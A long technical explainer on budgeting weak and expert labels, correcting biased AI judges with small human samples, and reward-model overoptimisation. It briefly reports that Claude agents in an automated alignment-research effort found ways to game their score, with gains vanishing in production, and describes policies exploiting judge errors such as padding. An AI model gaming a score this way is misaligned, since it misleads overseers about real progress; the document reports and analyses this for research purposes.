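Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, assigned prices to weak and expert labels and looked for the best mixture at each budget. Their weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They trained the student model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on expert labels for different examples, ending each stage when accuracy on held-out labels stopped improving. The held-out labels counted towards the budget.

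Mallen and Belrose priced an expert label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. These prices are notional, since the authors have in mind tasks where a reliable label costs far more than a dollar. If reliably judging whether some code has a security flaw cost $2,000, their $257 budget would correspond to $514,000. The budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model, which stands in for a cheap labeller who is already available.

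The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score 50 per cent. Mallen and Belrose report the accuracy and the best share of weak labels; the label counts are calculated from the prices.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Weak labels | Expert labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 1.0 | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 1.0 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
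| $257 | 0.9 | about 1,220 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 0.3 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0.0 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

A budget of $65 buys either 65 expert labels, too few to train the model well, or 650 weak ones, which get it to 70 per cent. Mallen and Belrose call this the *quantity-dominant* regime. By $257, there are enough weak labels for training to approach its limit. Most of the remaining error comes from the teacher's bias, so an extra dollar is better spent on expert labels. This is the *mixed* regime, where using both kinds of label beats using either alone. In the *quality-dominant* regime, at $4,097, the budget buys enough expert labels to train the model without weak ones.

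The shares are proportions of labels, not of money. With a weak-label share of 0.9, the average label costs 0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $1, or $0.19, so $257 pays for about 1,350 labels. Experts provide a tenth of these but receive over half the money. With a budget of $1,025, they receive 96 per cent. These figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded. At $257, experts would receive 64 per cent of the money if the true weak-label share were 0.85, and 34 per cent if it were 0.95.

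A team does not need to find the best mixture exactly. With a budget of $1,025, two variants of the training method reached the same 82 per cent accuracy with 90 per cent weak labels, each with an uncertainty of about 2 points. On a slightly different group of five datasets, Mallen and Belrose found it best to buy only expert labels for budgets of about $1,024 or more. Labels from a better weak model, with 4 billion parameters, made the mixed regime less pronounced, because training on weak labels alone then gave better results.

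Mallen and Belrose found that putting two weakly labelled examples before each question during training raised accuracy on a $65 labelling budget from 70 to 75 per cent, at no extra cost. Quadrupling the budget without the examples raised it to 77 per cent. Using weak or expert labels for the examples in the prompt made little difference, but the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a great deal.

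### Why larger models need fewer, better labels

Mallen and Belrose then varied the size of the student model on MMLU, a set of exam questions, using weak labels that were 70 per cent accurate. Even 1,024 expert labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B had learned in pretraining, whereas 256 brought out most of what Llama-3 70B had learned. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten expert labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels were not worthwhile for it at any budget.

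A small model has to learn part of the task from its labels, which takes many examples. A large model may only need to learn which question to answer, and a few dozen reliable examples can be enough for that. In the break-even rule, n > v/b², a larger model reduces v, the variance that comes from having few labels, but doesn't change b, the bias of the weak labels, so fewer expert labels are enough to outperform the weak ones.

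Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on this point weak. They couldn't train GPT-4o-mini in quite the same way as the Llama models, and its earlier training may have made MMLU unusually easy. The result also depends on the model already knowing the subject. If a model hasn't learned to recognise a subtle security flaw, a handful of expert labels will not enable it to do so.

### When it helps to learn from a proxy first

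*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, by Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), gives conditions under which training on a proxy first provably reduces the amount of expert data needed. In their example, student doctors provide many prescriptions and an experienced doctor provides a few. Two patients of similar age and lifestyle describe a recurring morning headache in different words. The student attributes it to stress and prescribes painkillers, while the expert knows that a headache after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. A third patient has a fever, nausea and back pain. The student recommends rest, a healthy diet and exercise, but the expert orders a heart trace.

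Training on all the prescriptions together would mostly teach the student's habits, because the student's prescriptions far outnumber the expert's. Zhu and colleagues instead learn the student's policy first and then use the expert's data to correct it. Their proof requires four conditions:

1. The student and the expert group patients identically. Two patients get the same advice from the expert exactly when they get the same advice from the student.
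2. Any advice that the expert gives to some patient is advice that the student also gives to somebody, though perhaps to the wrong person.
3. A small number of dimensions is enough to describe all of this advice. Sensible medical advice is a tiny part of all possible text, so this is plausible.
4. When the student's advice to two patients is similar, the expert's advice to them cannot be wildly different.

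Under these conditions, the student's data can teach a model how to read a patient's description and how to phrase medical advice. The model then still needs an *adapter*, a function that translates the student's judgement into the expert's. The adapter might learn that when the student would prescribe painkillers for a certain kind of headache, the right answer is a blood test. If a thousand patients fall into 20 groups, the expert only has to correct the advice for each group, rather than for every patient.

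In the proof, the number of expert comparisons sufficient for an error of ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(D+2), where D is the number of dimensions the adapter works in. Without the proxy, the much larger dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompt takes the place of D. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 when D is 3 and by 4,096 when D is 10. These are upper bounds on the number of comparisons needed, so the actual saving from using the proxy could be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the first stage has recovered the student's policy perfectly, which is reasonable only if proxy data is very plentiful.

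The first condition is the most demanding. If untrained crowd workers give the same advice for every headache, whether it comes in the morning or the evening, a model trained on their answers can represent all headaches identically. No adapter could then separate the dangerous ones, however good the expert's data. Zhu and colleagues do not expect crowd workers to meet the first, second or fourth condition in medicine. Their student doctor may not meet the first either, because a student who attributes all headaches to stress does not make the distinction that the expert needs.

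Crowd workers may still help in practice, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Zhu and colleagues report no experiments in their December 2024 manuscript and describe empirical tests as ongoing work. They published the theory at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. The theory does suggest that, before buying proxy labels, a team could usefully take pairs of cases that experts treat differently and check whether the cheap labellers treat them differently too, even if they get both wrong. Mallen and Belrose's weak labeller had trained on 8,000 correct answers to the same task, which made it closer to a student doctor than to a crowd worker, so a real team's cheap labels may well be less useful than theirs.

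### Sending hard comparisons to people

After deciding how many expert labels to buy, a team still has to choose which examples the experts will see. Routing sends the hard examples to experts and leaves the easy ones to an AI judge. Suppose the judge is right on 95 per cent of 800 easy comparisons and 60 per cent of 200 hard ones, or 88 per cent overall. If experts take the 200 hard comparisons and get all of them right, accuracy rises to 96 per cent. Giving them 200 randomly chosen comparisons instead would raise it only to about 90 per cent.

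Nobody knows in advance which comparisons are hard, so developers use a model's uncertainty as a guide. Mallen and Belrose tested *uncertainty sampling*, in which they trained the student on weak labels and then bought expert labels for the examples to which it assigned probabilities closest to 50 per cent. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent, a gain no larger than the measurement uncertainty. It made no difference at the other budgets. The experts also cannot start labelling until training on the weak labels has finished.

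*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested the same idea on hate speech in TikTok comments. With human labellers, choosing the most uncertain comments instead of random ones raised F1, a 100-point score that accounts for missed cases and false alarms, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, depending on which of four language models was trained on the labels. Changing the labeller had a larger effect. On one model, $316 of human labels gave a score of 72.6, while $29 of labels from a GPT model gave 77.1. The larger set of AI labels scored higher than the human labels on three of the models and lower on the fourth. Human labellers are not necessarily experts, and sending them hard cases helps only if they label those cases better than the judge does.

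Routing by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes. In the example above, the judge still gets 40 of the easy comparisons wrong. If the judge preferred the longer response in all 40, the experts never see the comparisons that would reveal this length bias. Sending experts some comparisons at random as well is a sensible precaution.

Uncertain comparisons can also be a poor choice for the AI judge to label. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simple reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 labels from one of 17 AI judges, and tested different ways of choosing which comparisons the judge labelled. They scored each method by *regret*, which here measures how far the resulting policy departs from one based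 on a large set of human votes.

| Labels added to the initial model | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 57.8% |
| Human labels only | 18.3 | 56.8% |
| Human, plus judge on the most uncertain comparisons | 13.4 | 57.1% |
| Human, plus judge on random comparisons | 4.9 | 58.2% |
| Human, plus judge on comparisons chosen to allow for its bias | 2.0 | 58.3% |

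Choosing the most uncertain comparisons to label left the reward model worse than it was before the new labels were added. Du and colleagues explain that selection can disturb a balance among the judge's errors. For example, a judge might overrate a chatty tone by 10 points on coding questions and underrate it by 10 points on personal advice. The errors cancel in an even mixture of the two, but if 80 per cent of the uncertain comparisons concern coding, the selected labels overrate a chatty tone by 6 points on average.

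Their own method models the judge's score as the human score plus a bias term, and prioritises comparisons where the two are easy to tell apart. It reduced regret by 29 per cent compared with the same design without the bias term. But it needs past comparisons labelled by both people and judges to learn the bias, and in simulations with few of these, the simpler design did better.

The poor result for human labels alone is weak evidence about value for money, because that condition had fewer labels in total and every method benefited from 8,575 earlier human-labelled comparisons that Du and colleagues left out of the budgets. The best and worst methods also differed by less than two percentage points in predicting human choices.

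Researchers have not settled on the best way to choose comparisons. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that standard criteria from experimental design, such as D-optimality, do not suit the structure of preference data. In Du and colleagues' tests, however, D-optimality came a close second to their own method.

Both the weak and the expert labels can come from AI models. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose using a fast reward model for most comparisons during reinforcement learning and a slower, more capable AI judge for the uncertain ones. This makes the strong judge practical to use, but it doesn't correct any bias that the judge shares with the reward model.

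### Tasks without checkable answers

Mallen and Belrose's questions all had known answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much a limited amount of expert feedback can achieve on two tasks without known answers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, critiquing each piece in detail and scoring it out of 100. The proxy for each task was the same small model that did the writing, prompted to grade the stories or plans.

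Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using roughly 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They defined these gains as the full performance gap. They then trained against the proxy, pausing at intervals to collect new critiques from the expert and update the proxy.

| Proxy | Stories: gap recovered | Research plans: gap recovered |
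|---|---|---|
| Small model with a plain grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with rubrics based on expert critiques | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Small model fine-tuned on a few thousand critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Small model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | not tested at this size |

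Mixing proxy and expert feedback worked far better than using the proxy alone, in line with Mallen and Belrose's mixed regime. As in their experiments, the more capable model, here Haiku, needed less help. It recovered 39 per cent of the gap with no expert training data, and rubrics did not improve on that.

The form of the expert's feedback mattered as much as its quantity. When Ye and Benton trained a story proxy on the expert's scores without the critiques, the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors within 200 steps of each update. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on the same number of full reports. Once a human expert has spent an hour reading a piece of work, a few more minutes explaining their judgement in writing may be worth more than a score for another piece.

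Here too, neither of the selection methods Ye and Benton tried produced a better proxy than random choice. One was to ask the expert about the pieces on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and the other was to ask about those on which the proxy and expert disagreed most. With the rubric method, most of the expert's effort went into checking. Comparing candidate prompts took 800 or more expert grades, and each check for declining quality took another 100. A labelling budget therefore has to include expert labels for checking whether the weak labels are working.

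The expert in these experiments was an AI judge, so the results show how efficiently a small model can learn to match a larger one's judgements. Human experts may be less consistent. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between training runs on identical data.

### From classification to preferences

Weak labels have been much less effective for preference comparisons than for other yes-or-no questions. When Burns and colleagues trained reward models on ChatGPT's comparison data, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, against about half on the classification tasks. Extra fine-tuning on the responses themselves and stopping at the ideal moment together raised this to between 30 and 40 per cent, but finding that moment required correct labels. Burns and colleagues do not explain the difference between the tasks. One plausible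 reason is that pretraining text contains the answers to science questions but not the tastes of a particular company's raters.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a later attempt on a chat dataset. Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. A group of Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit their attempts to a server for scoring, so correct labels guided their search even though the student trained on weak ones. Anthropic reports that the agents found unexpected ways to game the score. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

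Expert labels of preferences are also less reliable than the ones Mallen and Belrose used, which came with the datasets and counted as correct by definition. The agreement rates in the previous section imply that individual human raters are wrong on 16 to 25 per cent of comparisons. If a labeller errs at random with probability e, the signal in each label shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. On close questions, it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² such labels to match one correct label, which is 2.2 at an error rate of 16 per cent and 4 at 25 per cent. A team that buys ordinary human comparisons as its expert labels can therefore expect to need several times as many before it can drop the weak ones.

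Experts can also supply correct answers instead of comparisons. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derive a way to split a budget between having people do this and having them compare AI-generated answers. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pipeline for reward models, AI judges see up to eight relevant comparisons from a trusted set before they label a new one, so each trusted label can guide many cheap ones.

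Mallen and Belrose measured accuracy on a fixed test and did not train a policy against the resulting model, so their figures leave out the effect of optimisation pressure. Training on weak labels first and expert labels second, as they did, is a reasonable starting point for preferences, but their dollar thresholds are not. A team can set its own thresholds by training on a few mixtures of weak and expert labels and comparing the resulting policies on a small held-out set of expert judgements.

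## Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

The first section compared human and AI labels as separate ways to estimate a win rate. In that comparison, 400 human labels give a typical error of 2.5 points, while a judge with a 4-point bias gives an error of about 4 points however many labels it produces. A team can do better by combining the two. If people and the judge both label a small random sample of comparisons, the team can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it from the judge's result on a much larger set.

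### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general statistical method. Their own applications are in fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology, where a model can cheaply predict the result of a costly measurement. For an average such as a win rate, the estimate is

corrected estimate = (average AI label on the large set) + (average of human label minus AI label on the small set)

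Suppose the judge labels 10,000 comparisons between models A and B, and favours A in 55 per cent of them. The judge and a human rater then both label a random sample of 400 other comparisons from the same source, and they agree on 340. Of the 60 disagreements, the judge favours A in 39 and the human favours A in 21. The judge therefore gives A 18 more wins than the human does, or 4.5 percentage points over the 400 comparisons. Subtracting this from 55 per cent gives a corrected win rate of 50.5 per cent.

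The correction works whatever the size or cause of the judge's bias. If the true win rate is t and the judge's bias is b, the average AI label has an expected value of t + b. The average difference between human and AI labels has an expected value of −b, so adding the two averages gives an expected value of t.

What remains is chance error. The two sets are separate, so their variances add:

variance = Var(human − AI) / n + Var(AI) / N

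With n at 400 and N at 10,000, the second term is tiny. The first depends on how often the two labels differ. Their difference is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is almost exactly the disagreement rate. At 85 per cent agreement, the total is 0.15/400 + 0.25/10,000, or 0.0004, and the standard error is 2.0 points, against 2.5 for the human labels alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46.6 to 54.4 per cent. The judge's labels alone give an interval from 54 to 56 per cent, which looks much more precise but excludes the corrected estimate.

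At 75 per cent agreement, the plain correction is no more precise than using the human labels alone. When the models are evenly matched, a single human label has a variance of 0.25, and so does the difference between the human and judge labels. With less agreement, the team would do better to ignore the judge.

The small sample also has to represent the large set. A team that sends people only the hard comparisons, as in the routing schemes of the previous section, would measure the judge's bias on those and wrongly apply it to all comparisons. The judge must not depend on the human labels used to correct it. If a developer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 400 labels, the judge will look more accurate on those 400 than it is elsewhere, so the developer needs a fresh sample.

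### How much weight to give the judge

Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

corrected estimate = (human average) + (AI average on the large set − AI average on the small set)

In the example, people favoured A in 51.5 per cent of the 400 comparisons. The judge favoured A in 56 per cent of the same 400 but only 55 per cent of the large set, which suggests that the small sample overstated the preference for A by about a percentage point. The correction subtracts that point from the human figure. If the judge often disagrees with people, its results are a less reliable guide to the sampling error in the human figure, so the adjustment should be given less weight.

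Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the adjustment by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain correction. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ because the bracket averages to zero. When AI labels are plentiful, its variance is

[Var(human) − 2λ · Cov(human, AI) + λ² · Var(AI)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(human, AI) / Var(AI). Substituting that value back in leaves

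variance = (Var(human) / n) · (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. The factor 1 − ρ² is never above 1, so a badly chosen judge can no longer do harm, apart from a small cost of estimating λ from data. If both kinds of label split about evenly between the models, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 75 per cent gives a correlation of 0.5, and the variance falls by a quarter.

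The table applies both versions to 400 human labels and 10,000 AI labels. The last column gives the number of human labels needed without a judge to match the weighted version's error.

| Agreement | Correlation | Plain correction (points) | Weighted correction (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 440 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 530 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 760 |
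| 95% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1,810 |

The earlier agreement rates are mostly near the top of this table. Pairs of human raters agreed 63 to 77 per cent of the time, and the best judge in Google's comparison of human and AI feedback matched 78 per cent of confident human labels on summaries. A judge in that range saves between 7 and 31 per cent of the human labels. Noise in the human labels also limits the saving. If raters are wrong 16 per cent of the time, even a perfect judge saves only 46 per cent of their labels.

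*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that bias correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed when the judge is no better than the model it assesses. Developers testing their newest model are often in this position. Pooling several judges may not help much either. The 2026 paper found that different judges tended to depart from human votes on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

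Whether the correction saves money depends on how many AI labels the team buys. At the first section's prices of $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, the 10,400 AI labels cost $104. If the judge agrees with people 75 per cent of the time, spending that $104 on more human labels would reduce the error about as much. If the large set has only 2,000 items, the 2,400 AI labels cost $24 and the error is still 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 points for $424 spent on human labels alone. At $10 per human label, the cost of the AI labels hardly matters.

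The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older alternative best known from studies of disease prevalence, uses the small human sample to estimate how often the judge correctly identifies wins and how often it correctly identifies losses. It then solves for the win rate that would produce the observed AI labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this is less precise than the plain correction in large samples. In the example with 85 per cent agreement, their formula gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, slightly larger than that from using the human labels alone. The method uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about the win rate. Chen and colleagues also show that, for win-or-loss labels, the weighted correction is as precise in large samples as any method can be without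 further assumptions.

None of these methods corrects bias in the human labels. If raters favour confident answers and this shifts the win rate by 3 points, the corrected estimate will be off by 3 points too, with a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

### Looking for bias without human labels

Human labels are the expensive part, so it is tempting to estimate the judge's bias from its own verdicts. The usual attempt adds a term for length or formatting to the Bradley–Terry model and lets the data determine its size. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the data cannot do this. In their model, the probability that the judge picks response a, shown first, over response b is

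σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

where θ is a response's quality, x is 1 if the response is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the bonus for elaboration and κ is the bonus for coming first. Now raise the quality of every elaborate response by one point and lower c by one point. Every probability stays the same. If a judge's verdicts imply a score of 2 for an elaborate answer and 1 for a terse one, the elaborate answer may really be a point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add a point for elaboration. More verdicts only establish the scores of 2 and 1 more precisely. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Every value of c fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

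Software still returns a value for c, because the fit includes a prior assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested the correction where this was true, using 30 answers assembled from true and false statements. Five were fully correct, and some had empty elaboration added regardless of accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the corrected ranking placed 82 per cent of the fully correct answers in the top five, up from 50 per cent. But if better answers do tend to be longer, the correction removes credit for real quality along with the bias. It began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up, and it made rankings worse on two public datasets.

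Position bias is the exception. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that if position is the judge's only bias, judging each pair in both orders, the remedy described earlier, separates that bias from preference, while judging in a single order does not. It also points out that if human raters have to choose a winner, no number of labels is enough to determine how many comparisons they would have called a tie. A 60 per cent win rate could come from a population with no ties, or from one in which nine comparisons in ten were ties and the first response won 60 per cent of the rest.

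Xu and colleagues offer a similar solution for elaboration. The judge scores a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Their quality is equal by construction, so any difference in scores must be bias. This works well if the added text adds nothing useful, but if it contains an example that helps the reader, the developer would be treating a real improvement as bias.

Their other solution is to apply the correction only if it improves the judge's agreement with a few trusted labels. With ten or more labels, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although Xu and colleagues say that their sample can only show that the error rate is at most 6 per cent. The correction helped most with cheap judges and made no difference with the most capable ones, so developers have to repeat the check for each judge and task.

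Asking people easier questions does not remove the need for true labels either. Dong and colleagues, whose budget method appeared in the previous section, have two AI models each guess an answer. A person then either supplies the correct answer or, more cheaply, indicates which guess is closer. If the correct answers are missing or make up a negligible share of the data, the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge on the true value however much data the team collects. For example, if the models rate the politeness of a request at 3 and 4, raters would choose the 4 whether the true score were 5 or 7. Such comparisons can still be worth buying alongside true labels if they provide enough information for their price.

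A team can also use human labels to learn how the judges' preferences relate to human ones. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines verdicts from many judges, removes each judge's position bias and looks for patterns the judges share. It then assumes that human preferences are a mixture of these patterns and uses human comparisons to estimate the mixture. Ranking 50 models from human comparisons alone requires estimating 49 relative scores. If the human ranking follows the judges' consensus, the team only needs to estimate one number for how strongly it does so.

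This shortcut has its own break-even point. For k models, d patterns and n human comparisons, the expected excess error is about (k − 1)/2n for human comparisons alone and Δ + d/2n with the shortcut, where Δ is the misfit that remains under the best possible mixture. The shortcut is better while

n < (k − 1 − d) / 2Δ

With 50 models, one pattern and a misfit of 0.01 (predictions about 7 points off on close comparisons), the correction helps up to roughly 2,400 human comparisons. Beyond that, the misfit adds more error than the correction removes by reducing noise. Cai and colleagues therefore choose the weight on the AI data by how well the fitted scores predict held-out human comparisons.

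### Correcting the training loss

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average of a judge's verdicts but doesn't change the individual verdicts. That is enough for reporting a win rate, but a policy learns from the individual verdicts. If a judge's errors on coding questions and personal advice cancel, as in an example in the previous section, its win rate needs no correction, but a policy trained on its labels would learn both errors.

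Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to the training loss. Their main method, debiased DPO, starts from the direct preference optimisation described in the first section. Let ℓ be the DPO loss on one comparison, N the number of AI-labelled comparisons and n the number that people have labelled as well. The corrected loss is

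(1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)]

The first sum is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second estimates how much the loss changes because the labels came from a judge instead of people. In expectation, the AI terms cancel and leave the loss that human labels would have given. This holds for every policy that training might reach, so the correction can change what the policy learns about coding separately from what it learns about advice, as long as the human sample covers both.

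The bracket is zero whenever the two labels agree. When they disagree, it equals the policy's margin in favour of the response the human preferred, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. Minimising the corrected loss therefore pushes the policy towards the human choice on those comparisons. This push stays constant, whereas in ordinary DPO it fades once the policy clearly favours the chosen response. As a result, a flexible policy could fit a handful of disagreements too closely. The theory assumes bounded rewards, which prevents the margin from growing without limit.

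The weight wᵢ is needed when one model wrote the AI-labelled responses and another wrote the human-labelled ones. It is the probability that the first model would write the two responses being compared, divided by the probability that the second would. If the first model is twice as likely as the second to write each response, the comparison gets a weight of 4.

Xia and colleagues bound how much reward the trained policy loses relative to the best possible one. Up to a constant, the bound is

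(1/βε) · [√(K/N) + √(Kν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights)]

Here K measures how flexible the class of policies is, ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and ε is a lower limit on certain probabilities. The first term is chance error from the AI labels, which is small when there are many of them. The second is chance error in the correction, which is smaller when the disagreement rate is low. At 15 per cent disagreement, n human labels reduce this term as much as 6.7n would if ν were 1. The third term comes from errors in estimating the weights, and disappears if both sets of responses came from the same model. A smaller β makes all three terms larger.

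The bound shows how the error scales but not whether the AI labels are worth using. In the win-rate example, the plain correction helped only when disagreement was below 25 per cent. Like that correction, debiased DPO gives the AI labels full weight.

Xia and colleagues imitated an AI judge by reversing 40 per cent of the labels at random in datasets of preference comparisons. They then restored the true labels on a random 20 per cent of the comparisons. They trained one policy on the mixture as if all labels were equally reliable, another with the corrected loss, and a third on true labels only. On the sentiment task, a small model continued film reviews, and a classifier judged whether the policy's continuation or the starting model's was more positive. On the other tasks, an AI judge compared the policy's outputs with reference responses.

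| Win rate | Mixed labels | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction undoes most of the damage from the false labels, but the first three rows mainly test noise. Random reversal does not favour long, confident or well-formatted responses, whereas a biased judge would make the same mistake on every padded answer. With random reversal, the better response still wins 60 per cent of the time, so more labels of the same kind would still favour it, though more weakly than correct labels would.

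The experiment in the last row is more realistic. Qwen3-1.7B supplied the cheap labels. The much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for human labellers, as GPT-4o-mini did in the sentiment task, and also judged the results. The two Qwen models agreed on 62 per cent of comparisons. The correction closed about 60 per cent of the gap between mixed and true labels, compared with 92 per cent on the dialogue task with random reversals.

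The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the true 20 per cent of the labels. Using a judge that agrees with people 60 per cent of the time to estimate a win rate would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 4 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the true labels more influence, and discarding the false ones might have worked nearly as well.

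Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased identity preference optimisation, directly maximises the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the starting model's, without relying on the Bradley–Terry model. An AI judge estimates this probability on fresh responses during training, and the human sample supplies a weighted correction. The error bound includes the product of the judge's error and the error in the weights, which is small if either error is small. On the sentiment task, this method won 87.4 per cent of comparisons, against 79.9 per cent for its uncorrected version. Giving the human labels extra weight raised this to 89.6 per cent.

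### When the policy changes

A judge's bias is an average over particular responses, so it changes when the responses do. Suppose a judge favours a model by 20 points when its response is padded and is unbiased otherwise. If 20 per cent of the model's responses are padded, the average bias is 4 points, and a human sample will reveal it. The developer then trains against the judge, and padding spreads to 80 per cent of responses. The bias is now 16 points, but the old correction still subtracts 4. The remaining 12 points look like progress because they favour the newly trained policy.

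Optimisation makes this kind of change likely, for the reasons given under Goodhart's law. Responses that exploit a judge's weakness may have been rare or absent in the original human-labelled sample.

Weights like those in debiased DPO can compensate for a modest change in the policy's output. But if padded responses make up 2 per cent of a 400-label sample and 80 per cent of the new policy's output, the eight padded examples each need a weight of 40. They carry four-fifths of the total weight, and the sample is about as informative as 12 ordinary labels. If the sample contains no padded responses, weighting cannot show how the judge treats them. Xia and colleagues' assumptions exclude such cases by requiring probability ratios to stay within fixed limits.

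Long responses make these limits hard to satisfy. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 5 per cent more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000. The second method caps extreme weights to keep training stable, but this brings back some of the bias when the cap applies.

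Collecting new human labels on the current policy's responses is a more dependable remedy. A full correction with 400 labels at each of ten checkpoints would cost $4,000 at $1 a label. Smaller samples can at least show when the old correction no longer holds. If the judge and humans agree 85 per cent of the time, 100 new labels measure the judge's bias with a standard error of about 4 points, which is enough to detect a shift of 12 points but not one of 4.

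## How far a learned reward model can be optimised

The kind of error a reward model makes determines how far a developer can optimise a policy against it before scores on the target judgement start to fall. Best-of-n selection is the simplest case to work through, because it only picks among responses that the policy already writes.

Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an error with the same standard deviation. Both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the error is independent of the quality. Independent variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises the score by 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality accounts for half of the variance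 in the scores, so it rises by half as much, about 1.25. The other 1.25 is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, with everything measured from its average:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

A perfect reward model would have raised quality by 1.77, so an error as large as the signal removes about 30 per cent of the gain. Best-of-1,000 raises the score by 4.6 and quality by 2.3. With this kind of error, quality keeps rising at half the rate of the score however large n becomes, so the score overstates progress but further selection is never harmful.

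Label noise is seldom so harmless once a reward model has learned from it. If longer responses win a few too many comparisons by chance, the reward model will overrate long responses in general, and scoring more responses will not average out the error. Reward models trained on different samples make different mistakes of this kind, which is one reason to average several of them. But a policy trained against a single reward model can exploit errors caused by variance as easily as errors caused by bias.

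### Errors that turn gains into losses

An error that depends on the kind of response the policy writes can reverse the gain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible responses to one prompt. The reward model overrates one of them because of a superficial feature.

| Response | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward model's score |
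|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A spot check would probably miss the problem, because about 96 per cent of random pairs leave out C, and the reward model correctly ranks A above B.

The exact solution from the first section, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), shows how optimisation changes average acceptability. The average starts at 0.74. With β = 0.03, it rises to 0.86 because A has displaced B. With β = 0.005, the policy writes C 69 per cent of the time and the average drops to 0.55. As β approaches zero, the average falls to 0.4.

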